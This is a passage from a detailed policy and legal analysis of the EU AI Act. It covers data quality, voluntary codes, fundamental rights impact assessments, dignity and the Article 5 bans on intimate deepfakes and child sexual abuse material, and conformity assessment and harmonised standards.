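An inspector can ask to see nearly all of this. Where the expert group asked whether an organisation had considered data quality, the Act requires a set of documents. The articles are much less specific about results. Accuracy and robustness have to reach an "appropriate" level, and Article 10 doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use. A vendor whose tool passes one test of fairness and fails another can't tell from the Act whether it has done enough. It has to consult discrimination law, because Article 10 targets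 bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

The legislators also changed the standard for data quality. In the White Paper, the Commission had suggested data sets that were "sufficiently representative". The 2021 proposal, as quoted by Grozdanovski, was stricter and required data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. No large collection of CVs is free of errors, so no vendor using one could have met this requirement literally. The final Act requires data to be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. This wording is weaker, but an authority can reasonably enforce it. If everyone had been in breach of the stricter duty, enforcement would have been largely at the authority's discretion.

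The AI Act applies transparency more widely than the other requirements. For high-risk systems, the duties are mainly meant to help the deployer understand the system's output. But an employer that uses a high-risk system to help decide about job applicants must also tell them so, and one that uses such a system at work must inform the affected staff and their representatives beforehand. Article 50 also covers systems that are not high-risk. It requires that people be told they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and that deployers disclose deepfakes.

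Fairness lost much of its social side in the AI Act. The expert group's version included accessible design and stakeholder participation, as Smuha's list of the sub-points shows. Article 16 requires high-risk systems to comply with EU accessibility rules for people with disabilities, but no article requires vendors to consult the people their tools will rank.

### Voluntary codes under Article 95

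Most of what the legislators left out of the EU AI Act's duties appears in *Article 95*, on codes of conduct. These codes may cover the expert group's guidelines, environmental sustainability, AI literacy, diverse development teams, stakeholder participation and the effects of AI on vulnerable people and on gender equality. Companies can also use a code to apply the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk.

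Under Article 95, the AI Office, which is the part of the Commission that helps to supervise the Act, and the member states "shall" encourage and facilitate codes of conduct, but no company has to write or join one. A provider may draw up a code by itself and decide whether to involve civil society organisations. The article calls for "clear objectives and key performance indicators", so a code could contain a measurable promise, for example to cut the electricity a system uses per thousand queries by a fifth. A company that broke this promise would not breach the AI Act, though misleading customers about it might fall under consumer law.

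Energy use is the main exception. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document or estimate how much energy a model consumes. They do not have to reduce that consumption, and they must share the documentation with authorities on request but not with the public. Parliament's 2023 amendments would have gone further by requiring high-risk systems to be able to record their energy consumption and to allow their environmental impact to be calculated. The legislators decided against this, although the amendments showed that it was technically possible to write an environmental duty with an indicator attached.

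Social well-being is harder to turn into a duty, because a provider can rarely tell what its own product contributes to problems such as loneliness or political division. The expert group wanted developers to consider effects on society and democracy. The Act covers some of these concerns indirectly by listing systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk. But the duties for these systems concern risks to health, safety and rights, and nobody has to assess whether society is better off with them.

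### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Most of the duties described so far fall on the provider, who cannot know how each customer will use the product. Article 27 therefore makes some deployers assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. As adopted in 2024, it applies to:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services, for example in education, healthcare or social housing
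- any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance

The assessment has six parts. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often. It identifies the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It then explains how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how those affected can complain. *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* (Pavlidis, 2026) stresses that deployers must consider particular groups and not only the general population. Deployers may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, if they keep it up to date. If they have already assessed the risks to personal data under the GDPR, the new assessment supplements that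 one.

Article 27 exempts many high-risk uses. It covers only those listed in the Act's third annex, so it does not apply to AI that is high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. It also exempts systems for running critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, and most private companies. A city council that ranks job applications with AI has to carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same tool does not, even if it receives far more applications.

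Parliament's 2023 version of the assessment duty was broader, covering nearly all deployers of listed high-risk systems, including private employers, and effects on the environment as well as on rights. A deployer that could not find a way to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. In the final version, the deployer must describe its measures for handling the risks and report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products on sale, but Article 27 does not say that a bad result bars the deployer from using the system. Article 27 is also not among the deployer duties for which the Act sets maximum fines, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

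A bank only has to notify the authority, but public authorities must also enter a summary of their findings in an EU database. Most of the database is open to the public, so a journalist or a rejected applicant has something to dispute.

### Two readings of the result

Pavlidis argues that fundamental rights serve as legal thresholds and procedural triggers in the Act, not just as aspirations. One threshold is that a system on the high-risk list can escape the main duties only if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and never if it profiles people. A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights can count as a "serious incident", in the same category as physical harm. Equality bodies and data protection authorities can demand the documents that the Act requires and, if these are insufficient, request a technical test. If the CV-ranking tool seemed to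 disadvantage women, an equality body could therefore obtain the vendor's analysis of bias, which would be very hard to get without the Act.

Pavlidis also sees limits. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them, but only under certain conditions. Most of those affected will still know much less than the organisation they want to challenge. Member states may also differ in how well they can enforce the law.

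Grozdanovski is more sceptical about the 2021 proposal. He describes human rights in it as an "almost external" standard that products have to conform to, in a law whose stated purpose is to improve the internal market. But he does not conclude that the values were lost, since he thinks technical duties can protect rights in practice. The final Act added a right to an explanation and a right to complain to an authority, which resolves part of his criticism.

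Mesarčík and Slosiarová (2026), in *Between Principle and Practice*, measure the Act against a broader standard, digital humanism, a movement that wants technology to serve people, protect the environment and strengthen democracy. They find that the Act only partly fulfils these aims, notably through its attention to fundamental rights.

These judgements differ partly because the scholars started from different lists. Pavlidis looks for the rights in the EU's Charter, and two of these, non-discrimination and data protection, have authorities and procedures to protect them. Mesarčík and Slosiarová also look for values that no individual can easily claim in court, such as a healthy environment, and the legislators left those values mostly to Article 95. Mesarčík and Slosiarová's reading fits the expert group's own list better, since the group asked for all seven requirements to apply to every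 system. Pavlidis's argument is strongest for high-risk systems, but so far it rests on the wording of the articles, because no authority can yet enforce most of the duties for those systems.

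## Dignity: from founding value to specific prohibitions

Dignity is not one of the expert group's seven requirements, so the Commission had no heading for dignity when it turned that list into articles of the AI Act. The EU's legislators used dignity to justify other rules, mainly the bans in Article 5. They did not define it, and people who agree that AI should respect dignity can disagree about which systems to ban.

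### Intrinsic dignity and status dignity

*Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) divides the main meanings of dignity into two groups. Intrinsic dignity is the worth that all human beings have because they are human. The Christian tradition bases it on the belief that God created people in his image. Kant based it on people's capacity to give themselves moral rules, and concluded that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. On either view, a person cannot lose it. Status dignity depends on a person's rank, manners or merits, so some people have more of it than others, and humiliation can damage it.

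Intrinsic dignity and status dignity would require different things of an AI system. Suppose a welfare office uses software to select benefit claims for fraud checks. Intrinsic dignity would require the office to treat each claimant as a person whose reasons count. The office could not stop a woman's payments only because people with similar data often cheat, and it would have to let her explain herself to an official who could change the decision. This would apply even if she did not mind the check and nobody else knew of it. Status dignity would require the office not to degrade her, for example by sending a letter that calls her a suspect or by showing a fraud warning to everyone at the counter. An inspector could check this by asking claimants whether they felt humiliated, but people used to bad treatment might not complain.

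Rueda and colleagues identify a puzzle in the common warning that AI threatens human dignity. If intrinsic dignity is inviolable, an autonomous weapon cannot take it away from the soldier it kills. They suggest critics probably mean that someone treated the soldier as if he had none. If dignity instead means status, the puzzle does not arise, but critics then have to specify the harm to his standing.

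If intrinsic dignity rests on reason and moral autonomy, a machine that acquired both might have it, as the philosopher J.S. Gordon has argued. Rueda and colleagues take no position on whether the term "dignity" helps in the debate about machines. The AI Act mentions only the dignity of people and does not explain where it comes from.

### Six mentions in the AI Act

Rueda and colleagues count six uses of "dignity" in the Act as adopted in 2024. All six are in recitals.

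| Recital | Subject | How dignity appears | Binding rules on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | The expert group's principles | Something AI should respect, under human agency and oversight | Article 14, for high-risk systems only |
| 28 | Reasons for the bans | A Union value that the banned practices contradict | Article 5 |
| 31 | Social scoring | A right that scoring may violate | Article 5 |
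| 48 | Deciding which systems are high-risk | A right, the first in a long list | Articles 6 and 7 |
| 58 | AI that helps decide on public benefits | A right that such systems may infringe | The high-risk duties |
| 80 | Access for people with disabilities | Their inherent dignity | Article 16 |

The legislators therefore treat dignity as a value in some passages and as a right in others. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 28* and *Recital 48* reproduce two of these passages. A person can claim a right, whereas a value mainly guides the people who write and interpret the rules. But the distinction makes little practical difference under the AI Act, because no article forbids violating a person's dignity as such. A benefit claimant who complains to an authority has to point to a banned practice or a breach of some duty.

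*Human dignity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Teo, 2025) finds the role of dignity in the law "unclear and inconsistent", and the table supports this finding. *Human Dignity and Quantified Self* (Di Carpegna Brivio, 2026) is much more favourable, calling references to human dignity "prevalent throughout the AI Act". This is hard to reconcile with six mentions in 180 recitals and none in 113 articles.

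### Article 5 and its reasons

Recital 28 says that AI can provide new tools for "manipulative, exploitative and social control practices", and that these practices contradict respect for human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law, as well as rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. It does not link specific values to specific bans. A judge could cite dignity to interpret an unclear ban broadly, but a company arguing for a narrower interpretation could cite freedom.

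*Human dignity and AI* (Teo, 2023) identifies four interpretations of dignity: nobody should use people as mere instruments; certain vulnerable groups need protection; people should be able to recognise and exercise their own worth, including their autonomy; and humanity as a whole deserves protection. The next table sets these beside the bans of 2024 to compare the bans with what dignity might have required. The matching is rough because several bans would fit more than one row.

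| Interpretation | Closest bans in Article 5 | Examples of what Article 5 allows |
|---|---|---|
| People are not mere instruments | Some social scoring; untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases | Credit scoring |
| Vulnerable groups need protection | Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Exploitation that is unlikely to cause significant harm |
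| Self-worth and autonomy | Subliminal manipulation; inferring emotions at work or in education; predicting crime solely from a person's profile; deducing traits such as beliefs or sexual orientation from biometric data | Inferring the emotions of customers in a shop |
| Humanity as a whole | None directly | Care robots that replace most human contact |

Most of the bans come with conditions. A social score is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. Someone who takes intrinsic dignity strictly might object to any system that grades people's characters, whatever happens afterwards. The legislators banned the practice only where it has certain consequences, which are much easier to prove than a failure to respect someone's worth. An investigator can establish, for example, that a city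 refused a man's child a nursery place because of his unpaid parking fines.

The limits on emotion recognition, by contrast, are based more on power and free choice than on dignity. An employer may not use AI to infer whether staff are bored or angry, except for medical or safety reasons, but a shop may do this to its customers if it informs them and meets the high-risk duties. If it is degrading for a machine to read a person's face for signs of emotion at work, it is presumably degrading in a shop too. The legislators justify the limits by pointing to the imbalance of power at work and in education. This is a sensible place to draw a line, because a customer can leave a shop more easily than an employee can leave a job.

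Di Carpegna Brivio's account of dignity would lead to broader prohibitions than those in Article 5. She argues that algorithms turn a person into a "Quantified Self", a bundle of data that systems compare with other bundles. The statistical category a person is placed in then determines which opportunities they get and pushes them towards what is normal for their group. For example, a bank may reject a loan application because similar borrowers defaulted, which the AI Act allows subject to the high-risk duties. She still welcomes the Act as a beginning, partly because she reads the expert group's principles as limits on all AI, although the legislators made those principles non-binding.

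The Act's largest omission is autonomous weapons. Rueda and colleagues write that the dignity argument has had a "starring role" in the debate about them, but the Act does not cover military AI.

### The ban on non-consensual intimate images

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which otherwise mostly delayed or lightened duties, added two bans to Article 5 in 2026. The ban on fake intimate images shows most clearly how legislators can turn dignity into a requirement an inspector can check. They began with the harm, and in recital 11 they describe such material as sexual violence and abuse, particularly against women, and refer to the victims' dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life. In recital 14 they also cite the Charter's article on dignity.

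The next step was to define the material, which under the new point (ba) covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Recital 12 lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. With this list, two inspectors will nearly always agree on whether a picture shows intimate parts, even if they disagree about whether it violates someone's dignity.

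The legislators then made the prohibition depend on consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and must cover the particular generation or manipulation. A model who agreed to pose nude for a photographer has therefore not agreed to let an app turn the photograph into a sex scene. Anyone who offers a system intended for nude images of real people should also have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

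The last step was to divide responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

- producing the banned material is the system's intended purpose
- the system's design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse

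A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material. The following cases show how the rules would probably work.

| Case | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells an app for undressing people in photos | Yes | This is the intended purpose |
| A company offers a general image generator that does the same on request and has no filter | Yes | The outcome is foreseeable and the safeguards are missing |
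| The company adds state-of-the-art filters, a user finds a way round them, and the company closes the gap | Probably not | Safeguards must be adequate but need not be perfect |
| An advertising agency makes landscapes with the unfiltered generator | Not to the agency | Its purpose is lawful |
| A studio generates nude images of an actor who explicitly agreed | No | The actor consented |
| A photographer uses AI to brighten an existing nude photo | No | The exposure does not increase |
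| A man at home uses an app to undress a photo of a colleague | Not to the man, on the wording | His use is personal, so he is not a deployer |

In the last case, the new paragraph on use does not cover the man because it refers only to deployers. Recital 13 of the 2024 Act, in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, excludes people who use AI in a "personal non-professional activity" from that term. The company behind the app is still liable, and the man may have committed a crime, since the legislators note that the same conduct can violate criminal law.

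The main uncertainty is now the meaning of "adequate" rather than "dignity". Recital 12 lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. An authority could enter several hundred requests, including known tricks for evading safeguards, and count how many produce the prohibited material. It would still have to decide how many are too many, as with the five-point margin in the hiring example. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

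The second new ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It distinguishes between providers and deployers in the same way as the first, but it has no exception for consent and does not require the material to depict an identifiable child. The legislators included wholly synthetic material because they see it as a grave risk to human dignity and children's rights, and because it may normalise abuse.

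### What the ban leaves out

The ban on intimate images does not cover a realistic fake of a politician in her underwear if it shows no intimate parts and no sexual activity. It also does not cover a fake video of her drunk and begging for money, which could badly damage her standing, though the deployer must disclose that the video is a deepfake. Both fakes are serious violations of dignity if dignity means standing that others can damage.

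Some of this narrowness was deliberate. In recital 14, the legislators describe the bans as "closely tailored" and defend them as justified limits on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. A vaguer ban on degrading images would cover political satire, and providers of image generators could not know in advance what to block. Recital 12 also protects virtual fitting rooms, medical images, and artistic nudes that do not realistically depict identifiable people. It is less obvious why a realistic picture of a named woman in her underwear, made without her consent, deserves the same protection.

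The law also targets the AI system rather than the images it produces. Shortly before the ban took effect, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes, and report that this affects one in six women members. "Associated" includes search results whose content may have disappeared or never existed. The researchers found manipulated images of eight members, all women, still online. They also found what they call gateway sites, which linked 22 members' names, with a portrait or biography, directly to tools for generating such images.

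Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover gateway sites, which may not provide any AI system themselves, and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. They also found no fixed deadline in EU law for platforms to take down such images, whereas new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom allow 48 hours. Article 5 does little to help a victim get a picture removed, though the legislators preserved any remedies she has under national law, including for violations of her dignity.

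Enforcement had barely begun when the ban started to apply on 2 December 2026. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online that afternoon, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that seemed to be offline was subject to Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The Commission had sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information on how they prevent the spread of such tools.

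A first-day count cannot show whether the ban will work, because authorities need time to identify operators and hear their side. The Estonian case suggests that the ban will work soonest against companies that authorities can reach, where a clear definition helps. But Shultz and colleagues note that many of the sites are small and offshore.

### Slogan, proxy or useful breadth

In a 2003 editorial, *Dignity is a useless concept*, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics either restate more precise ideas, such as respect for persons and their autonomy, or are mere slogans. Rueda and colleagues make a similar case about AI, objecting that people often use the word to stir up feeling against a technology without giving reasons, and that it frequently stands in for equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm. They also show that dignity can support opposite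 conclusions. Authors have invoked it both for and against care robots for older people, and sex robots might respect the dignity of disabled people's sexual lives while offending against the dignity of women.

The 2026 amendment offers a test of the charge that dignity is a proxy. The legislators could have deleted the word from recital 11, kept autonomy, integrity and private life, and still written the same ban on intimate images, because everything in that ban depends on consent. This supports Macklin. The ban on child sexual abuse material is a harder case for her, since wholly synthetic images involve no identifiable person whose autonomy the maker has ignored. A critic could still say that the real reason for this ban is the risk of harm to other children, which the legislators also mention.

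Defenders of the concept think its breadth is useful. In 2020, Zardiashvili and Fosch-Villaronga proposed human dignity as the basis for governing robots, and Rueda and colleagues cite them as arguing that its flexibility is a reason to adopt it. The idea can cover both objectification, where someone treats a person as lacking autonomy, and dehumanisation, where human contact disappears from a practice such as care. A care home could obtain valid consent from every resident and protect their data, yet still leave them alone with machines all day. A critic could not identify this problem by checking consent and privacy, but might by considering dignity. Rueda and colleagues would answer that the critic should object to the loss of human contact instead. They are right when it comes to drafting a rule, because an inspector can count hours of contact with staff, but the broader word is more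 useful earlier, when nobody has yet worked out what is wrong.

In a 2008 comparison of human rights judgments, the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden found that judges share only a minimal core idea of dignity: every human being has intrinsic worth, others must respect it, and the state exists for the individual, not the reverse. Beyond that, they differ widely. He still thought the concept valuable because it gives judges a common language for justifying how they apply human rights in their own countries. Di Carpegna Brivio observes that courts use dignity in cases such as assisted suicide even though its exact legal scope is unsettled. She adds that under the Italian constitution, dignity limits private as well as public power, which matters where companies hold most of the data.

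Her strongest claim is that dignity is exempt from balancing against other interests, but the ban on intimate images does balance it. A provider whose safeguards are reasonable and adequate has a defence even if some victims' images get through, and the legislators justified the whole ban as proportionate. An absolute rule would probably have forced providers to withdraw general image generators, since no filter is perfect.

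### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 7 requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in activities throughout the life of AI systems. This is a duty under international law for states that ratify the convention, whereas the AI Act keeps the word "dignity" in its recitals.

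But Article 7 leaves governments to choose the measures. It names no practices, and a provider can't breach it, because only the parties to the convention have duties under it. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party may either apply the convention's principles or address the risks in some other suitable way. The convention doesn't cover national defence. Article 16 requires the parties to assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but not to impose one. A conference of the parties follows up on the convention but can't fine anyone. A government could report a ban on nudification apps to the conference as a measure under Article 7, or it could report only that it had paid for a public information campaign.

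## Trust, conformity assessment and technical standards

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans few systems. Most AI that could seriously harm people may go on sale in the EU once its provider has shown that it meets the requirements for high-risk systems. This check, called conformity assessment, is meant to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness" (recital 123). Whether a system that passes deserves trust depends on what the legislators meant by "trustworthiness" and on the technical standards that specify the requirements in detail.

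### Two different things to promote

Trust is the attitude of relying on someone or something and expecting not to be let down. Trustworthiness is the property that makes this attitude reasonable. A jobseeker may trust a CV-ranking tool that is hardly better than chance because its website looks professional, or distrust a carefully tested one because a previous employer treated her badly. Advertising might increase trust without improving the systems. If a government wants people to trust the right systems, it has to get the systems improved and give people some way to tell good ones from bad.

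The Commission wanted both, largely because it wanted people to use AI. In the White Paper, it named a lack of trust as a main obstacle to wider use. The legislators kept uptake as an aim in Article 1 of the AI Act and repeated it in the first recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The reasoning is that rules will make AI systems more trustworthy, and that people will notice this, trust the systems more and then use them more. A law can directly influence only the first step. People may never hear that a system passed a check, and many use software despite distrusting it, because their employer bought it.

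### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Regulation & Governance* in 2024 that the EU had conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. On their reading, the EU wants citizens to trust AI but regulates risk. It bans some uses whose risks it considers unacceptable, admits others to the market once providers have reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and then calls the admitted systems trustworthy. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they concluded that this idea of trust is simplistic and that the EU is overselling what its law can do. They also warned that people's trust might not match the trustworthiness of the systems in use.

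The Act's text partly supports them. Article 9 requires the provider to take measures such that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment, but the provider runs the risk management system, so in practice the provider makes it first. Ferrario points out that the legislators also link high levels of trustworthiness to reducing the risks of high-risk systems.

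But other duties apply however small the provider thinks the risk is. A provider whose CV-ranking tool cannot record events breaks the law even if it has calculated that the tool will almost never harm anyone. The tool must also come with instructions and allow human oversight. The Act therefore treats trustworthiness as acceptable risk plus a good deal of documentation and control, and Laux and his colleagues' criticism fits Article 9 better than it fits the Act as a whole. Their criticism is most convincing about who judges whether the risk is acceptable, since the provider need not consult the applicants, who would bear most of it.

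One reply to the complaint that the Act won't produce trust is that a law can certify only conduct. A driving examiner confirms that someone can drive but doesn't promise how passengers will feel, and perhaps nobody should expect more of a conformity assessment. This reply is fair, but it doesn't justify the European Commission's broader claim, on its web page about the Act, that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". It also doesn't address the risk that an official mark will increase people's trust in a tool that passed a weak check.

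### Commitments and relationships

Ferrario offers a more demanding account of trustworthiness that auditors can still use. He starts from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. For AI, the commitments cover matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanations, always for a particular intended use. The provider records each commitment and how far the system will meet it. A mathematical function then combines the results into a single level of trustworthiness, which the provider can track over time.

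Written commitments give a buyer something to check, but the single overall level is less attractive because it can hide a decline in one requirement. If a hiring tool becomes more accurate for most applicants but less fair to older ones, the total may stay the same, depending on the weights chosen. Ferrario regards the overall view as an advantage, since a system may meet one requirement slightly less well and still work properly as a whole. An older applicant, however, would want to see separate figures for accuracy and fairness.

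*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that meeting legal, ethical and technical standards does not make a system trustworthy, because trust is a moral relationship between people, which AI only mediates. A patient who relies on a diagnostic program is really relying on the hospital, the developers and whoever will answer for a mistake. People whom institutions have watched or discriminated against may therefore have good reason to distrust a program that complies with every rule.

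Amugongo and two colleagues draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relations with others. They propose four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and publicity about design. Developers would work with a community for years rather than consult it once, and would document whom they consulted and how they built those people's values into the system. The researchers give illustrative cases from healthcare and education, but these can't show that the method increases trust or that the resulting systems deserve more of it.

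Their account explains why a conformity mark may not win people's trust. The account is harder to turn into law, since no authority can order a hospital and its patients to have a good relationship. An authority could ask for the record of consultations, but providers might then treat the record as one more form to fill in, which is the attitude the researchers object to.

### A hiring tool on its way to the CE mark

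Suppose a company with forty employees wants to sell a tool that ranks job applications. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, the company would go through roughly these steps:

1. It manages the risks under Article 9 and tests the tool against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand.
2. It compiles the technical file. Besides the design, data and tests, the file must cover why the chosen performance measures are suitable, which standards the company applied and how it will monitor the tool after sale. The Omnibus lets companies of this size use a simplified form.
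3. It sets up its quality management system. The effort may be in proportion to the company's size, as long as the tool still complies.
4. It carries out the conformity assessment. It compares its quality system with Article 17 and the technical file with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the file.
5. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it takes responsibility for the tool's compliance.
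6. It adds the CE mark, the same two letters that appear on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in the EU database.

No outsider has examined the tool. A jobseeker can't tell this from the letters CE alone, but when an outside body has taken part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

The provider must then monitor how the system performs in use, and must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Ferrario describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints to protect older patients and changes the explanations it gives to doctors. The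 provider maintains that it is still the same system, but many of the doctors disagree and want a full reassessment.

Under the Act, a provider can retrain a program without a new conformity assessment if the original assessment described the retraining and showed that the program would still comply. This is sensible for software that changes every week, but it rewards providers for describing future changes as broadly as the authorities will allow.

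### When an outside body has to check

A notified body is a testing or certification organisation that a member state has designated to carry out outside checks. The Act requires these checks less often than people tend to assume.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| AI for hiring, exams, credit, public benefits and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Listed biometric systems, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
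| Listed biometric systems, where it has not, or where no such standards exist | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

Annex XIV, which the Omnibus added, shows that notified bodies have a small role in the listed uses. Of those uses, its codes for notified bodies cover only remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

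In 2026, the European Union clarified that a manufacturer of a regulated product does not need an outside check merely because the product contains high-risk AI. Where the law on the product lets manufacturers assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards, they may still do so, provided they also apply standards, or specifications issued by the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. No complete set exists yet, so manufacturers will be able to use this option only if the missing documents are available before the duties for these products start in August 2028.

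The legislators explain in recital 125 why they limited outside checks, at least at first: professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the different risks of systems such as hiring tools. A provider that checks its own system also takes a legal risk, because an authority can later demand the file and fine the provider for breaches. But employers may have used a hiring tool on thousands of people before an authority opens the file.

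### How a standard acquires legal effect

A company that assesses its own AI system needs to know what "appropriate" accuracy means before it declares that the system complies. Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The AI Act follows this model.

The Commission starts by sending a request to the European standards organisations. It sent the request for AI to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Experts write the drafts in JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that the two organisations set up in June 2021. Anyone can comment on a draft through the national bodies during a public enquiry, after which the members normally hold a formal vote.

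The European Commission reviews the finished standard, according to its *General FAQ*. If it finds that the standard accurately reflects the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard then benefit from the presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements it covers, as the Commission notes in its 2025 request.

In a review in February 2025, about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The European Commission described the review in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission also said it had rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, as a way of meeting Article 17, partly because the standard uses a different concept of risk.

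The definition of risk determines whose losses count. International management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people and their rights. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects a woman who never finds out, the company's objectives may not suffer, but the harm to her still counts under the Act's definition.

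### The standards in late 2026

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the Act, on quality management systems. According to the Digital Policy Alert tracker, the two organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. For now, its effect is more limited than CEN-CENELEC's claim that it "changes everything" suggests. A company that follows it has a recognised way to organise its work under Article 17, but still has to show by other means that its data, accuracy and human oversight are good enough.

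The other main standards are drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development in July 2026. Some drafts had reached public enquiry by then. CEN and CENELEC's members received the risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May. iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for the drafts on logging (*prEN 18229-1*) and cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) give the same month.

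| Subject | Document | Related article of the Act | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Public enquiry, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Public enquiry, 28 May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Public enquiry, 7 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development, July 2026 |
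| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| Quality of data sets | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | In development, July 2026 |

The logging draft was due to reach its enquiry in February 2025 but was more than fifteen months late. iTeh Standards lists 30 May 2027 as the forecast publication date. If the Commission again needs three months to add the reference, the makers of hiring tools will then have about three months to apply the standard before their duties start on 2 December 2027. The legislators had already postponed the duties to that date, partly because the standards were late.

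In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten the procedure. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. The organisations call this exceptional and temporary. But if a trade union pointed out that a draft ignored part-time workers, the committee could publish the text unchanged and correct it later, when companies were already relying on the first version.

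The quality management standard apparently went through a formal vote rather than taking the shortcut. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* dates the start of the standard's enquiry to 30 October 2025, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* records that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026.

### What "acceptable" leaves to the engineers

The passage in Article 9 about acceptable risk leaves much for the drafters and the provider's staff to decide. Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply through the hiring tool each year, and 1,000 of them have a career gap from caring for a child or a sick parent. The engineers can choose between two versions of the tool.

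| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected, no career gap (9,000 people) | 450 (5%) | 540 (6%) |
| Wrongly rejected, career gap (1,000 people) | 150 (15%) | 100 (10%) |
| Wrongly rejected in total | 600 | 640 |

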